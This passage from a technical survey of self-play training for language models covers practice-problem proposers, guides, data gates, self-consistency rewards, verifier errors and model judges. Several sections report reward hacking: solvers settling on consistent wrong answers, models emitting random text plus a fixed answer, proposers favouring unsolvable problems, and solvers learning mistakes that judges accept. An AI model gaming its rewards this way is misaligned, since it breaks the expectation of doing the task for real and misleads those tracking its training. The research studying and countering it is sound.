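Suppose two problems are written for the same target. The first is a useful lemma, which the solver proves in two of eight attempts, for a difficulty reward of 0.75. The guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, for a score of $4+1+1=6$. The product of the two rewards is $6\times0.75=4.5$. The second is a tangle of unrelated "or" clauses with a complexity of 3, which the solver proves in one of eight attempts. Its difficulty reward is higher, at 0.875, but the guide's score is zero. Because the two rewards multiply, extra difficulty can't compensate for a score of zero.

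The method assumes that a model can recognize a useful stepping stone more easily than it can write one. It also needs some outside help. To write the rubric, Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems as they appeared, and told the guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they saw. They also trained the guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the scoring format only 55% of the time.

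The full method solved more targets than the best version of plain reinforcement learning, and its fitted long-run ceiling was 7% higher. Plain reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 targets in a run of 4 million outputs. The full method solved nearly a tenth of these within 8 million outputs. Its longer run gave it an advantage, but it made steady progress on these targets from the start. It also overtook STP, an earlier self-play method designed for Lean, after about 1 million outputs.

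### What each part contributes

Three further runs removed parts of the method.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer is trained | Guide | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most throughout; fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer than without the guide, but more than plain reinforcement learning |
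| No targets in the prompt | No | Yes | No | No more than plain reinforcement learning |

In the run without a guide, over 80% of the proposer's problems ended in "or" statements, compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. For one geometry target, the proposer in the full method wrote a version that assumed an ordering of the side lengths, a case that a proof of the target needs. Without the guide, the proposer wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

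The run without a guide also gave the solver more solvable problems, so someone watching only the supply of training data would have thought it was going better. The fitted ceilings differ by only 1.6 points, and the fitting procedure alone can shift a ceiling by about 1.1 points. But the full method was ahead at every point in training, which is stronger evidence than the fit.

Showing the proposer a target mattered more than the guide did. In runs without a guide, removing the targets from the prompt eliminated the whole gain over plain reinforcement learning. The proposer still produced plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but practicing on them didn't help the solver with the targets.

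AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a frozen model to write practice problems. In Bailey's run, freezing the proposer helped until the solver outgrew the proposer's fixed range of problems. Fewer problems were then suitable for training, and the loop gradually turned back into plain reinforcement learning.

A frozen guide may have a similar limit. Bailey and colleagues expect the features of a useful stepping stone to change as the targets get harder. They suggest training the guide to prefer the kinds of problems that have led quickly to solved targets. Their data offer weak evidence that this could work. Among the last 300 targets solved, the share of practice problems suitable for training rose as the solver got closer to solving the target. However, a solver improving for any other reason would also solve more of its practice problems.

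### When the solver's attempts stop varying

The proposer's reward depends on the solver sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. Bailey and colleagues changed the solver's training objective to CISPO to test what happens when this variation disappears. Like GRPO, CISPO compares the attempts in a group, but it limits the size of updates differently. They chose CISPO because an earlier study found it reached the highest final accuracy in long runs of ordinary reinforcement learning.

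Under CISPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, and pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. The proposer gets no reward at either extreme, so it had nothing to learn from. The fitted ceiling was about the same as for CISPO without self-made problems.

The average pass rate can hide this failure. If the solver has a 40% chance on every problem, about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, the average is the same, but no group contains both. Plotting the distribution of per-problem pass rates or logging the solver's entropy reveals the difference.

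The objective in step 4 of the method avoided the collapse. It ignores failed attempts and stops training on a problem once the solver succeeds more than half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing proofs that already come up reliably. This may be why it preserved more variety. Entropy still declined slowly when the solver trained on targets alone, but stayed stable when the solver also trained on self-made problems. The two roles seem to support each other, since new problems keep the solver's attempts varied and varied attempts give the proposer a usable reward. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could still work with an added reward for entropy or a KL penalty toward the starting model.

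### Repetition that a wording check misses

Putting thousands of targets in the prompts pushes a proposer toward many different topics. R-Zero has no targets and instead penalizes questions worded like others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training even though the questions became more repetitive.

They identify two reasons. The penalty doesn't cover questions from earlier rounds, so the proposer can return to them. It also compares the wording of questions, not the methods needed to solve them. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can look quite different from one about cars and wheels but require the same equations.

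R-Diverse therefore has a coding model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variable names. A second model turns the program into a vector, and the trainer compares vectors to measure similarity. A memory stores the vectors of usable questions from all earlier rounds. If $m$ is a new question's highest similarity to anything in the memory and $a$ is its average similarity to everything there, the penalty is

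$$P=\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-0.5)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,a-0.25).$$

For $m=0.9$ and $a=0.35$, the penalty is $0.2+0.05=0.25$, half the maximum reward for difficulty. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions that differ from every earlier one but still fall in a crowded area. A separate penalty covers repetition within the batch. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data so that the solver doesn't forget earlier skills.

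GPT-4o judged whether new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds. Under R-Zero, the share of new questions judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Under R-Diverse, it fell from 59% to 53%, still more than half.

Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and then fell to 42.9. On Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Diverse raised the average from 49.2 to 56.5, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and ended at 53.1. For the 4B model, removing the memory penalty and the old questions lowered the final score to 49.6, and going back to comparing words lowered it to 50.5. The questions also kept getting harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 47.5% on first-round questions to 39.0% on fifth-round questions.

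Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *OCNR*, reward novelty directly. They train a detector to recognize questions the solver has already trained on, and give the proposer a higher reward for questions the detector doesn't recognize. The detector uses the solver's internal representations, so a question counts as new only if the solver processes it differently from old ones. They report that this prevents the decline in later rounds on mathematics and coding.

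Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits in *Questioning the Questions*, where they rebuilt both methods from their published descriptions and compared them with their own method, R-Quest. The table gives each method's best average on the same seven benchmarks within five rounds.

| Method | How it looks for repetition | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | – | 46.2 | 24.9 |
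| R-Zero | Similar wording in the batch | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | A detector of past training questions | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | Similar solution programs, now and in earlier rounds | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | A frozen model that judges whether two questions are the same exercise | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse leads R-Zero by 0.7 points on the Qwen model here, compared with 3.5 in its developers' tests. Reimplemented methods may perform worse than the originals, and best scores leave out the later decline the methods are meant to prevent. R-Quest also filters out invalid questions, so its lead doesn't come entirely from better control of repetition.

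Li, Huang and colleagues also measured how much the wording check misses. By the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of R-Zero's training questions, and the check had split the most common type into 22 clusters. R-Zero penalizes each question by its cluster's share of the batch. If one type fills 22% of a batch but the check splits it evenly into 22 clusters, each question loses 0.01 instead of 0.22.

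R-Quest instead compares each question with $K$ others chosen at random from the batch and withholds the difficulty reward if any of them is the same type of exercise. If a share $p$ of the batch is of that type, the question passes this check with probability about $(1-p)^K$.

| Share of the batch with the same type | Chance of passing, $K=8$ | Chance of passing, $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
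| 20% | 17% | 3% |

The stricter setting produced more varied questions but lower mathematics scores in every round. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that it also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver could still have learned from.

Variety alone didn't prevent collapse either. In ten-round runs with the Qwen model, R-Zero's score fell to 34.6, well below the untrained model's, while R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the last round. R-Quest declined mildly without its novelty check, but it collapsed late in the run when it kept that check and lost the filter for invalid questions. When the answer key is the solver's own majority answer, the solver learns errors from unanswerable questions, however varied they are.

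### Searching for problems with a frozen proposer

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (DEO), train only the solver. They begin with what an ideally trained proposer would do. Suppose a frozen model writes problem $x$ with probability $\pi_0(x)$, the problem's difficulty reward is $r(x)$, and training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best possible proposer then writes each problem with probability

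$$q(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

DEO approximates this distribution by searching for suitable problems. In each round, the frozen model writes 2,000 problems and then proposes up to five rewrites of each. The solver attempts every rewrite to estimate its reward $r'$. The rewrite replaces the current version with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\;e^{(r'-r)/\beta}\right).$$

The search always accepts a rewrite with a higher reward. With $\beta=0.1$, it also accepts a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 about 37% of the time, which helps it move away from problems it can't improve directly. In one case, the frozen model turned a question about the remainder of a large power into one about the smallest power with a given remainder, and the reward rose from 0 to 0.89.

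Deng and colleagues ran three rounds and averaged seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero on the same hardware. With the 4-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised the share of problems in the desired difficulty range from 51% to 69%. Even without rewriting, the frozen proposer came close to R-Zero on the Qwen models and did better on OctoThinker, so training a proposer may not be worth the extra time for a short run.

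A frozen proposer can also be a commercial model that the trainer can't modify. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and rewrite the problems raised the 4-billion-parameter solver's score from 47.6 to 49.6. This meant the loop was no longer self-contained, though the solver still produced its own answer keys.

Three rounds are too few to tell whether DEO avoids the issue that Bailey and colleagues saw with their frozen proposer. Rewriting problems to suit the current solver should delay it, but the frozen model is still limited to problems it can write. DEO also has no memory between rounds and no outside check on its answers. A rewrite may make the solver less certain by making a question ambiguous.

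### When the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) derives conditions under which a proposer never runs out of useful theorems. It represents all theorems as points in a network and connects two only if any solver of the kind being trained does about equally well on both. The proposer picks a theorem with a known proof and moves at random to a connected one. If the solver can prove the new theorem often enough, the theorem and its proof join the training data for the next round.

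The result rests on five assumptions:

1. Training starts from a set of theorems with known proofs.
2. After training on theorems with known proofs, the solver succeeds with probability at least $p$ on all but a small share $\epsilon$ of theorems drawn from the same distribution.
3. The solver's success rates on two connected theorems differ by at most $p/2$.
4. The proposer can list all the theorems connected to a given one.
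5. The network is infinite and well connected. For a proposer that chooses evenly among connected theorems, this means that for any finite set of theorems, the number of connections leading out of the set is at least $1/\kappa$ times the total number of connections its members have, for some fixed $\kappa$.

The second and third assumptions make progress possible. If the solver proves a theorem with probability $p$, it proves a connected theorem with probability at least $p/2$, so a modest number of attempts will usually produce a proof. The fifth ensures that there is always plenty of new ground next to what the solver already knows. If $\epsilon<1/(2\kappa^2)$, the number of theorems that the solver can prove after $t$ rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

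$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}.$$

In an endless branching tree where every theorem has three connections, any connected group of $n$ theorems has $n+2$ connections leading out of it, against a total of $3n$, so $\kappa=3$ works. The error $\epsilon$ must then be below $1/18$, or about 5.6%. At $\epsilon=1\%$, the guaranteed lower bound grows by about 10% per round, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds. If the theorems instead form a single endless line, a connected group has only two connections leading out of it, whatever its size. No fixed $\kappa$ works in that case, so the theorem doesn't guarantee growth.

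A trainer can't easily check these assumptions for a real solver, especially the third, which has to hold for every model training could produce. The growth rate is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. It suggests that a proposer should move in small steps from what the solver can already prove, and that the loop will stall if those steps lead to a narrow range of similar problems.

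Even exponential growth doesn't guarantee useful knowledge, because the new theorems could all be ever longer arithmetic exercises. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can prove. If two solvers prove equally many theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over more of the network has more within reach. They suggest a proposer that favors neighboring theorems leading to different parts of the network, and a way to train a model to estimate which ones do.

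### Anchoring the proposer in real material

Checking answers doesn't keep self-made problems realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, for example, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) train one model both to create bugs and to fix them. Unit tests confirm that a repair works, but as Choi and colleagues point out, they can't confirm that the bug was realistic. The bugs became difficult in unrealistic ways, and the model got better at fixing artificial bugs but worse at fixing bugs in human-written code. To counter this, the researchers reward the model for creating bugs that resemble those in a small reference set.

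Wei and colleagues use real programs but artificial bugs, so the realism of the bugs depends on the proposer's instructions.

*GASP* (2026) anchors the proposer to a set of real coding problems that are very hard for the solver. The proposer first writes an easier version of one of these, and its reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. It then writes a harder version of its own problem, and its reward is highest when the solver succeeds 10% of the time. These problems serve as steps toward the real one, much like the lemmas that Bailey's proposer writes for an unsolved theorem.

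In SPICE (2025), the proposer reads a passage from a document and writes a question about it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The passage supplies new subject matter and an answer that doesn't depend on the solver's majority vote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* instead shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human-labeled problems into the solver's training.

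| Anchor | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved target problems | A direction, and a direct measure of success | Whether a practice problem really helps with its target |
| Hard real coding problems | A direction, with steps of increasing difficulty | Skills that those problems don't need |
| Real bugs | Realism | Whether the reference set is broad enough |
| Documents | New facts and a wide range of topics | Which questions are worth asking |
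| A few human examples | A style and a standard to follow | Most of the range of possible problems |

These projects use different tasks and models, so their scores can't show which anchor is best. The choice depends on the goal. If the goal is to solve a known list of problems, that list is a good anchor. A general assistant has no such list, so documents are a better way to keep the range of topics wide.

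### Planning a long run

The following order starts with the cheapest choices and adds a trained proposer only when the simpler setup has stopped working.

1. Collect target problems and remove those that are too easy or false. Bailey and colleagues discarded theorems that existing provers already proved often. They also had a prover attempt the negation of each theorem, since a theorem is false if its negation has a proof.
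2. Train the solver on the targets alone with several objectives, and keep one that solves many targets without losing entropy. This run is also the baseline that self-play has to beat.
3. Add a frozen proposer that sees one unsolved target at a time. Count how many of its problems the solver solves sometimes but not always. When that number starts to fall, have the proposer rewrite its problems to suit the current solver.
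4. If the supply still runs short, train the proposer with a difficulty reward multiplied by a guide's score. Do a long trial run first and read the problems, because the guide's rubric has to cover the flaws that this proposer actually develops.
5. If a few types of exercise begin to dominate, add a memory of past problems and penalize repeated methods. Start with a mild penalty so that the proposer can still write harder versions of familiar problems.
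6. Track simple properties of the problems that are not part of any reward, such as their average length and the share taken up by the five most common types. If these move far from the same figures for the targets, return to an earlier checkpoint of the proposer, even if the solver is solving more of its problems than before.

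## Filtering the training data and choosing the reward

A filter called the *data gate* determines whether each problem a proposer writes enters the training data. The trainer also chooses the reward, which determines how to score the answers to each problem.

A *grounded reward* checks each answer against an anchor. If running the program in a problem gives the output $o^*$, an answer $a$ earns

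$$R_{\text{grounded}}(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=o^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A *self-consistency reward* needs no answer key. The trainer samples $n$ answers and gives each one the share of the group that agrees with it:

$$R_{\text{self}}(a_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a_i].$$

R-Zero's majority vote is a simpler version, which pays 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other.

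Suppose the correct output is 3 and all 16 of the solver's answers are 5. Each answer earns the full self-consistency reward of $16/16=1$, although its grounded reward would be 0. GRPO makes no update under either reward, but a trainer who logs only the self-consistency reward sees a perfect score.

If ten answers are 5 and six are 3, the correct answer, the wrong answers each get a reward of $10/16=0.625$ and the correct ones get $0.375$. After GRPO's normalization, the wrong answers have an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. The grounded reward would reverse the signs, giving −0.77 and +1.29. If the ten matching answers had been correct instead, the two rewards would have produced identical updates. The self-consistency reward therefore helps on problems where the solver's majority answer is right and does harm where it is wrong.

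### Seven runs with and without a gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The solver predicts a Python program's output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction problems. The gate is a similar validity check that requires a program to run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal in a readable format can enter the training pool.

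The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. The grounded version checks the solver's answers against Python's output. The ungrounded version checks them against the output the proposer supplied, so the proposer can earn a high reward by supplying a wrong one.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language of their own, with 15 operators and two integer variables. Each valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations on each task.

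| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
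| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run learned if the gate was on and collapsed if it was off, whatever the rewards. With the gate on, replacing both grounded rewards lowered the score by only four points. In the small language, only the ungated runs with a self-consistency reward collapsed, while the ungated runs with a grounded solver reward ended near where they started. Each score in that column comes from 150 test problems, so chance can move it by about four points, and the differences among the top few runs are weak evidence that one is better than another.

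### Two routes to collapse

With a self-consistency reward and no gate, the solver learned to give consistent answers, whether or not they were correct. In Python, within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 while its accuracy was close to 0. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, corrupted problems earned higher rewards than clean ones, so low rewards did not limit their influence on training.

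The grounded runs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like side effects or Python's randomized ordering. For example, a program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time. Even a solver that traces the program without error matches the stored output only by luck, so the reward is a poor measure of its skill. The small language has no such programs, which is consistent with the milder result there. These unpredictable outputs explain why the Python solver stopped learning, but they don't fully explain why its accuracy fell so far below the starting 0.14.

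In Python runs where the solver had a self-consistency reward and there was no gate, training collapsed into false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was grounded than when it was ungrounded. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured problems, so the solver's answers converge faster. The solver's reward doesn't depend on whether those answers are correct.

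This explanation is tentative. It is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other claim, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy than the other run, 0.38 against 0.18. The safer conclusion is that a grounded reward for the proposer doesn't protect a solver whose own reward is ungrounded.

### A gate that leaks

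Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admits a fixed share of the programs it should reject. They used the Python task with an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency reward for the solver.

At 5% leakage, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

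At 40% leakage, the average over several kinds of task was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. A trainer who compared only those two numbers would have seen a small improvement and missed the failure. With a strict gate, the average reached 0.619.

The share of invalid problems in the training pool depends on both the leakage rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. If half of the proposals are invalid, 5% leakage makes about 5% of the admitted problems invalid. If 90% are invalid, the same leakage makes 31% of the admitted problems invalid. The safe leakage rate can therefore change during training if the proposer starts writing more or fewer invalid problems.

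In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate and 0.668 in the run that leaked at 5% from the beginning. There is no obvious reason for a late leak to do more damage than an early one, so results may vary considerably from run to run, and the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

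The strict gate gave the best accuracy, but late in training only about 0.7% of proposals were eligible for the pool. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused stored problems, and stalled after about step 440. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that problems suit the solver's level, not to the validity check. Loosening the gate didn't raise the eligible share until the solver had already collapsed. The researchers recommend occasionally adding outside problems or scheduling problem difficulty.

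### Valid problems are not always enough

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, and that no reward is enough without one. They tested only one 4-billion-parameter model on two output-prediction tasks, for at most 700 steps per run, and they report no repeated runs. The grounded solvers in the small language also stayed stable without the gate, because the interpreter already ruled out ambiguous answers.

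The successful self-consistency runs also had an anchor, because Python checked every problem before the solver saw it. The experiment shows that this check can be a sufficient anchor on these tasks, but not that a loop can work without one.

Experiments on human-written problems give reason to doubt that a gate is always enough. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with a majority vote over 32 answers as the only reward. On two of three problem sets, the model's best scores were about the same as those from training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the model's performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept helping.

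When the model collapsed, its self-assigned reward rose suddenly and it moved sharply away from its starting distribution. It wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

A filter that checks only whether problems are valid would have admitted nearly all of this data. Output prediction may be less prone to collapse, and Pu's runs may have been too short for collapse to occur.

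### Why self-generated rewards help and then hurt

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Suppose the majority answer to a question has probability $p$, and training uses a majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for one round then gives that answer the probability

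$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each full round multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. If this factor is 2, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

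Whether this helps depends on how often the model's initial preference is correct. Suppose a model answers six questions correctly 60% of the time and four others correctly 20% of the time, and whenever it misses one of those four, it gives the same wrong answer to that question. Its average accuracy is 44%. Once it always gives its majority answer, it gets the first six right and the other four wrong. Its accuracy rises to 60%, although it hasn't learned the answer to any question on which its majority was wrong.

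By this argument alone, accuracy should rise and then level off. To explain why it later falls, we have to drop the assumption that the majority answer never changes. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so it can also learn a general habit that makes its answers agree, such as giving the template answer that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

He et al. tested five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each separately. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways.

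| Reward | How the model failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Next-word predictions far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short, since each extra token lowers the product |
| Low entropy (two versions) | The model padded its answers with repeated text |

Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The amount of data mattered more. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With so few problems, training can make the model fully confident in each answer without changing its general behavior. This stability is useful for adapting a model to a small test set, but a self-play loop keeps supplying new problems.

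Some of the early gain doesn't depend on correct labels. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong, and scores on other mathematics tests still rose. A short rise in scores is therefore weak evidence that a self-generated reward is accurate.

They also propose choosing a starting model by how long it trains before collapsing. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under a majority-vote reward also gained more from training on true answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training. Measuring collapse as the researchers define it, by how often the reward matches the truth, requires an answer key, though they say the test doesn't need one.

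Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage:

- Stop early, using a small labeled set. Holding out 1% of the training problems was enough to find a point close to the peak.
- Take the majority answers from a fixed early version of the model. Training was more stable and scores were about as good as with constantly updated labels.
- Train on the easiest third of the problems. Selecting the ones with the largest majorities requires no labels, and the model kept improving over three passes.

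The last two fit poorly with an open-ended loop. A fixed model can't reliably label much harder problems, and a proposer rewarded for difficulty proposes fewer easy ones.

### How much error a reward can contain

A grounded reward can also be wrong, for example when unit tests miss a bug. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do when the set of problems is fixed. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, training with GRPO changes it at the rate

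$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model gets better or worse.

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J=0.5$. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with it takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier but reaches the same result. With one that accepts 60% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, $J=-0.1$ and training makes the model worse. In tests on Python problems with artificial verifier errors, training switched from improving a 3-billion-parameter model to making it worse near $J=0$, as predicted.

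Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how errors in test results affect the training of Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of 374 programming problems. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a set probability, making a new random draw each time. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within a point of the 0.890 reached without errors, and at 30% it was two points lower. These estimates are rough, since the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points. Pu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that training tolerates a 15% error rate.

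Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average update before clipping is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the correct one. At a 20% reversal rate, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of the correct size. Updates from later draws tend to cancel the mistaken ones.

Consistent errors don't cancel out. In the same study, when a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the tests and judged programs without running them, the solver's score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training with real tests. It then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871.

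Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answer keys gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. Earlier studies had reported surprisingly good results from training on keys that were supposed to be entirely incorrect, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those keys were right. They removed the correct keys before making their comparison.

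Human mistakes were harmful too. The pair corrected 372 of 600 examples from a widely used set of database questions. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

If the answer key for a question is wrong, $J$ is negative for that question, because correct answers get a reward of 0 and the wrong answer in the key always gets 1. The model can learn the wrong answer to some questions even when the average $J$ over all questions is strongly positive.

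### Why a loop tolerates less error

The share of problems with wrong answer keys stays the same during training if the problems are fixed, but in a self-play loop the proposer can learn to write more of them. A problem with a wrong key has a pass rate near zero, so a reward of 1 minus the pass rate is close to its maximum. Suppose 5% of proposals have wrong keys and the extra reward doubles their odds each round. After five rounds, they would make up 63% of proposals. Absolute Zero's rule of giving no reward for a zero pass rate helps, but the proposer still gets a high reward when the solver occasionally matches a wrong key by mistake.

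The solver then trains on these problems, and its attempts determine the next proposals' rewards. Pu and colleagues attribute the low tolerance for leakage in their experiment to this kind of feedback. They treat the gate as a verifier with $J=1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the leakage rate. This value is positive at any leakage rate below 100%, yet accuracy had collapsed at 40%.

The comparison is loose because Rad's $J$ measures mistakes in scoring answers, not in admitting problems to the training data. The leak experiment also used a self-consistency reward, which itself makes mistakes. It shows that tolerance figures from fixed problems don't carry over to a self-play loop, but not how much of the difference comes from the proposer.

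### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

Many tasks have no executor or answer key, so trainers often use a language model as the judge. A judge's error rates can change even if its parameters don't, because the solver learns to write the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions without written reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. $J$ fell from 0.31 to 0.06 over training. If it had stayed at 0.31, that would have been enough for steady improvement.

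Using several judges gave little protection against wrong answers. Zhou had models from three families check the answers and accepted only those that all three approved. This panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, apparently because the models tend to accept the same kinds of mistake.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a weak solver can exploit a judge more than a strong one can. When the solver could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points.

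The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Instructing the judge to recompute the answer hadn't helped. Using the stricter procedure as the training reward also prevented the problem from developing. But the judge could solve about 93% of these questions itself, far more than the solver, which had to answer without reasoning. The remedy offers less protection when the judge can't solve the question either.

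### Training the judge along with the solver

Essays, plans and advice have no single correct answer for a judge to commit to. One approach is to keep the judge fixed and filter the tasks. In *SCOPE* (2026), a frozen copy of the starting model writes a scoring guide for each task from a source document, then uses it to score the solver's answers. The same frozen model also filters the tasks. Without this filter, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks unrelated to the document.

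A fixed judge may stop being useful once the solver's answers are better than it can tell apart. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge as well. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver gets low scores from the judge, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting.
2. The trainer keeps the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps to raise its scores.
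3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers, learning to score the better one higher.

Chu's group labels one answer in each pair as better based on how the answers were produced, because labels based on the judge's own scores would reinforce its mistakes. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The judge trains with the same pairwise loss as GAD's discriminator, except that the answer labeled better replaces the teacher's answer.

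These labels rest on assumptions that can fail. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and its judgments matched little more than half of the first-round labels overall. For solver-versus-proposer labels, the match was 88% in the first round and fell to about 66% later. For combined answers, it was only 21% in the first round, but it passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70% to 80% as the solver got better at the individual parts.

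The judge had also been trained beforehand, as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. That training is an important source of outside information, although the method is described as using "zero data".

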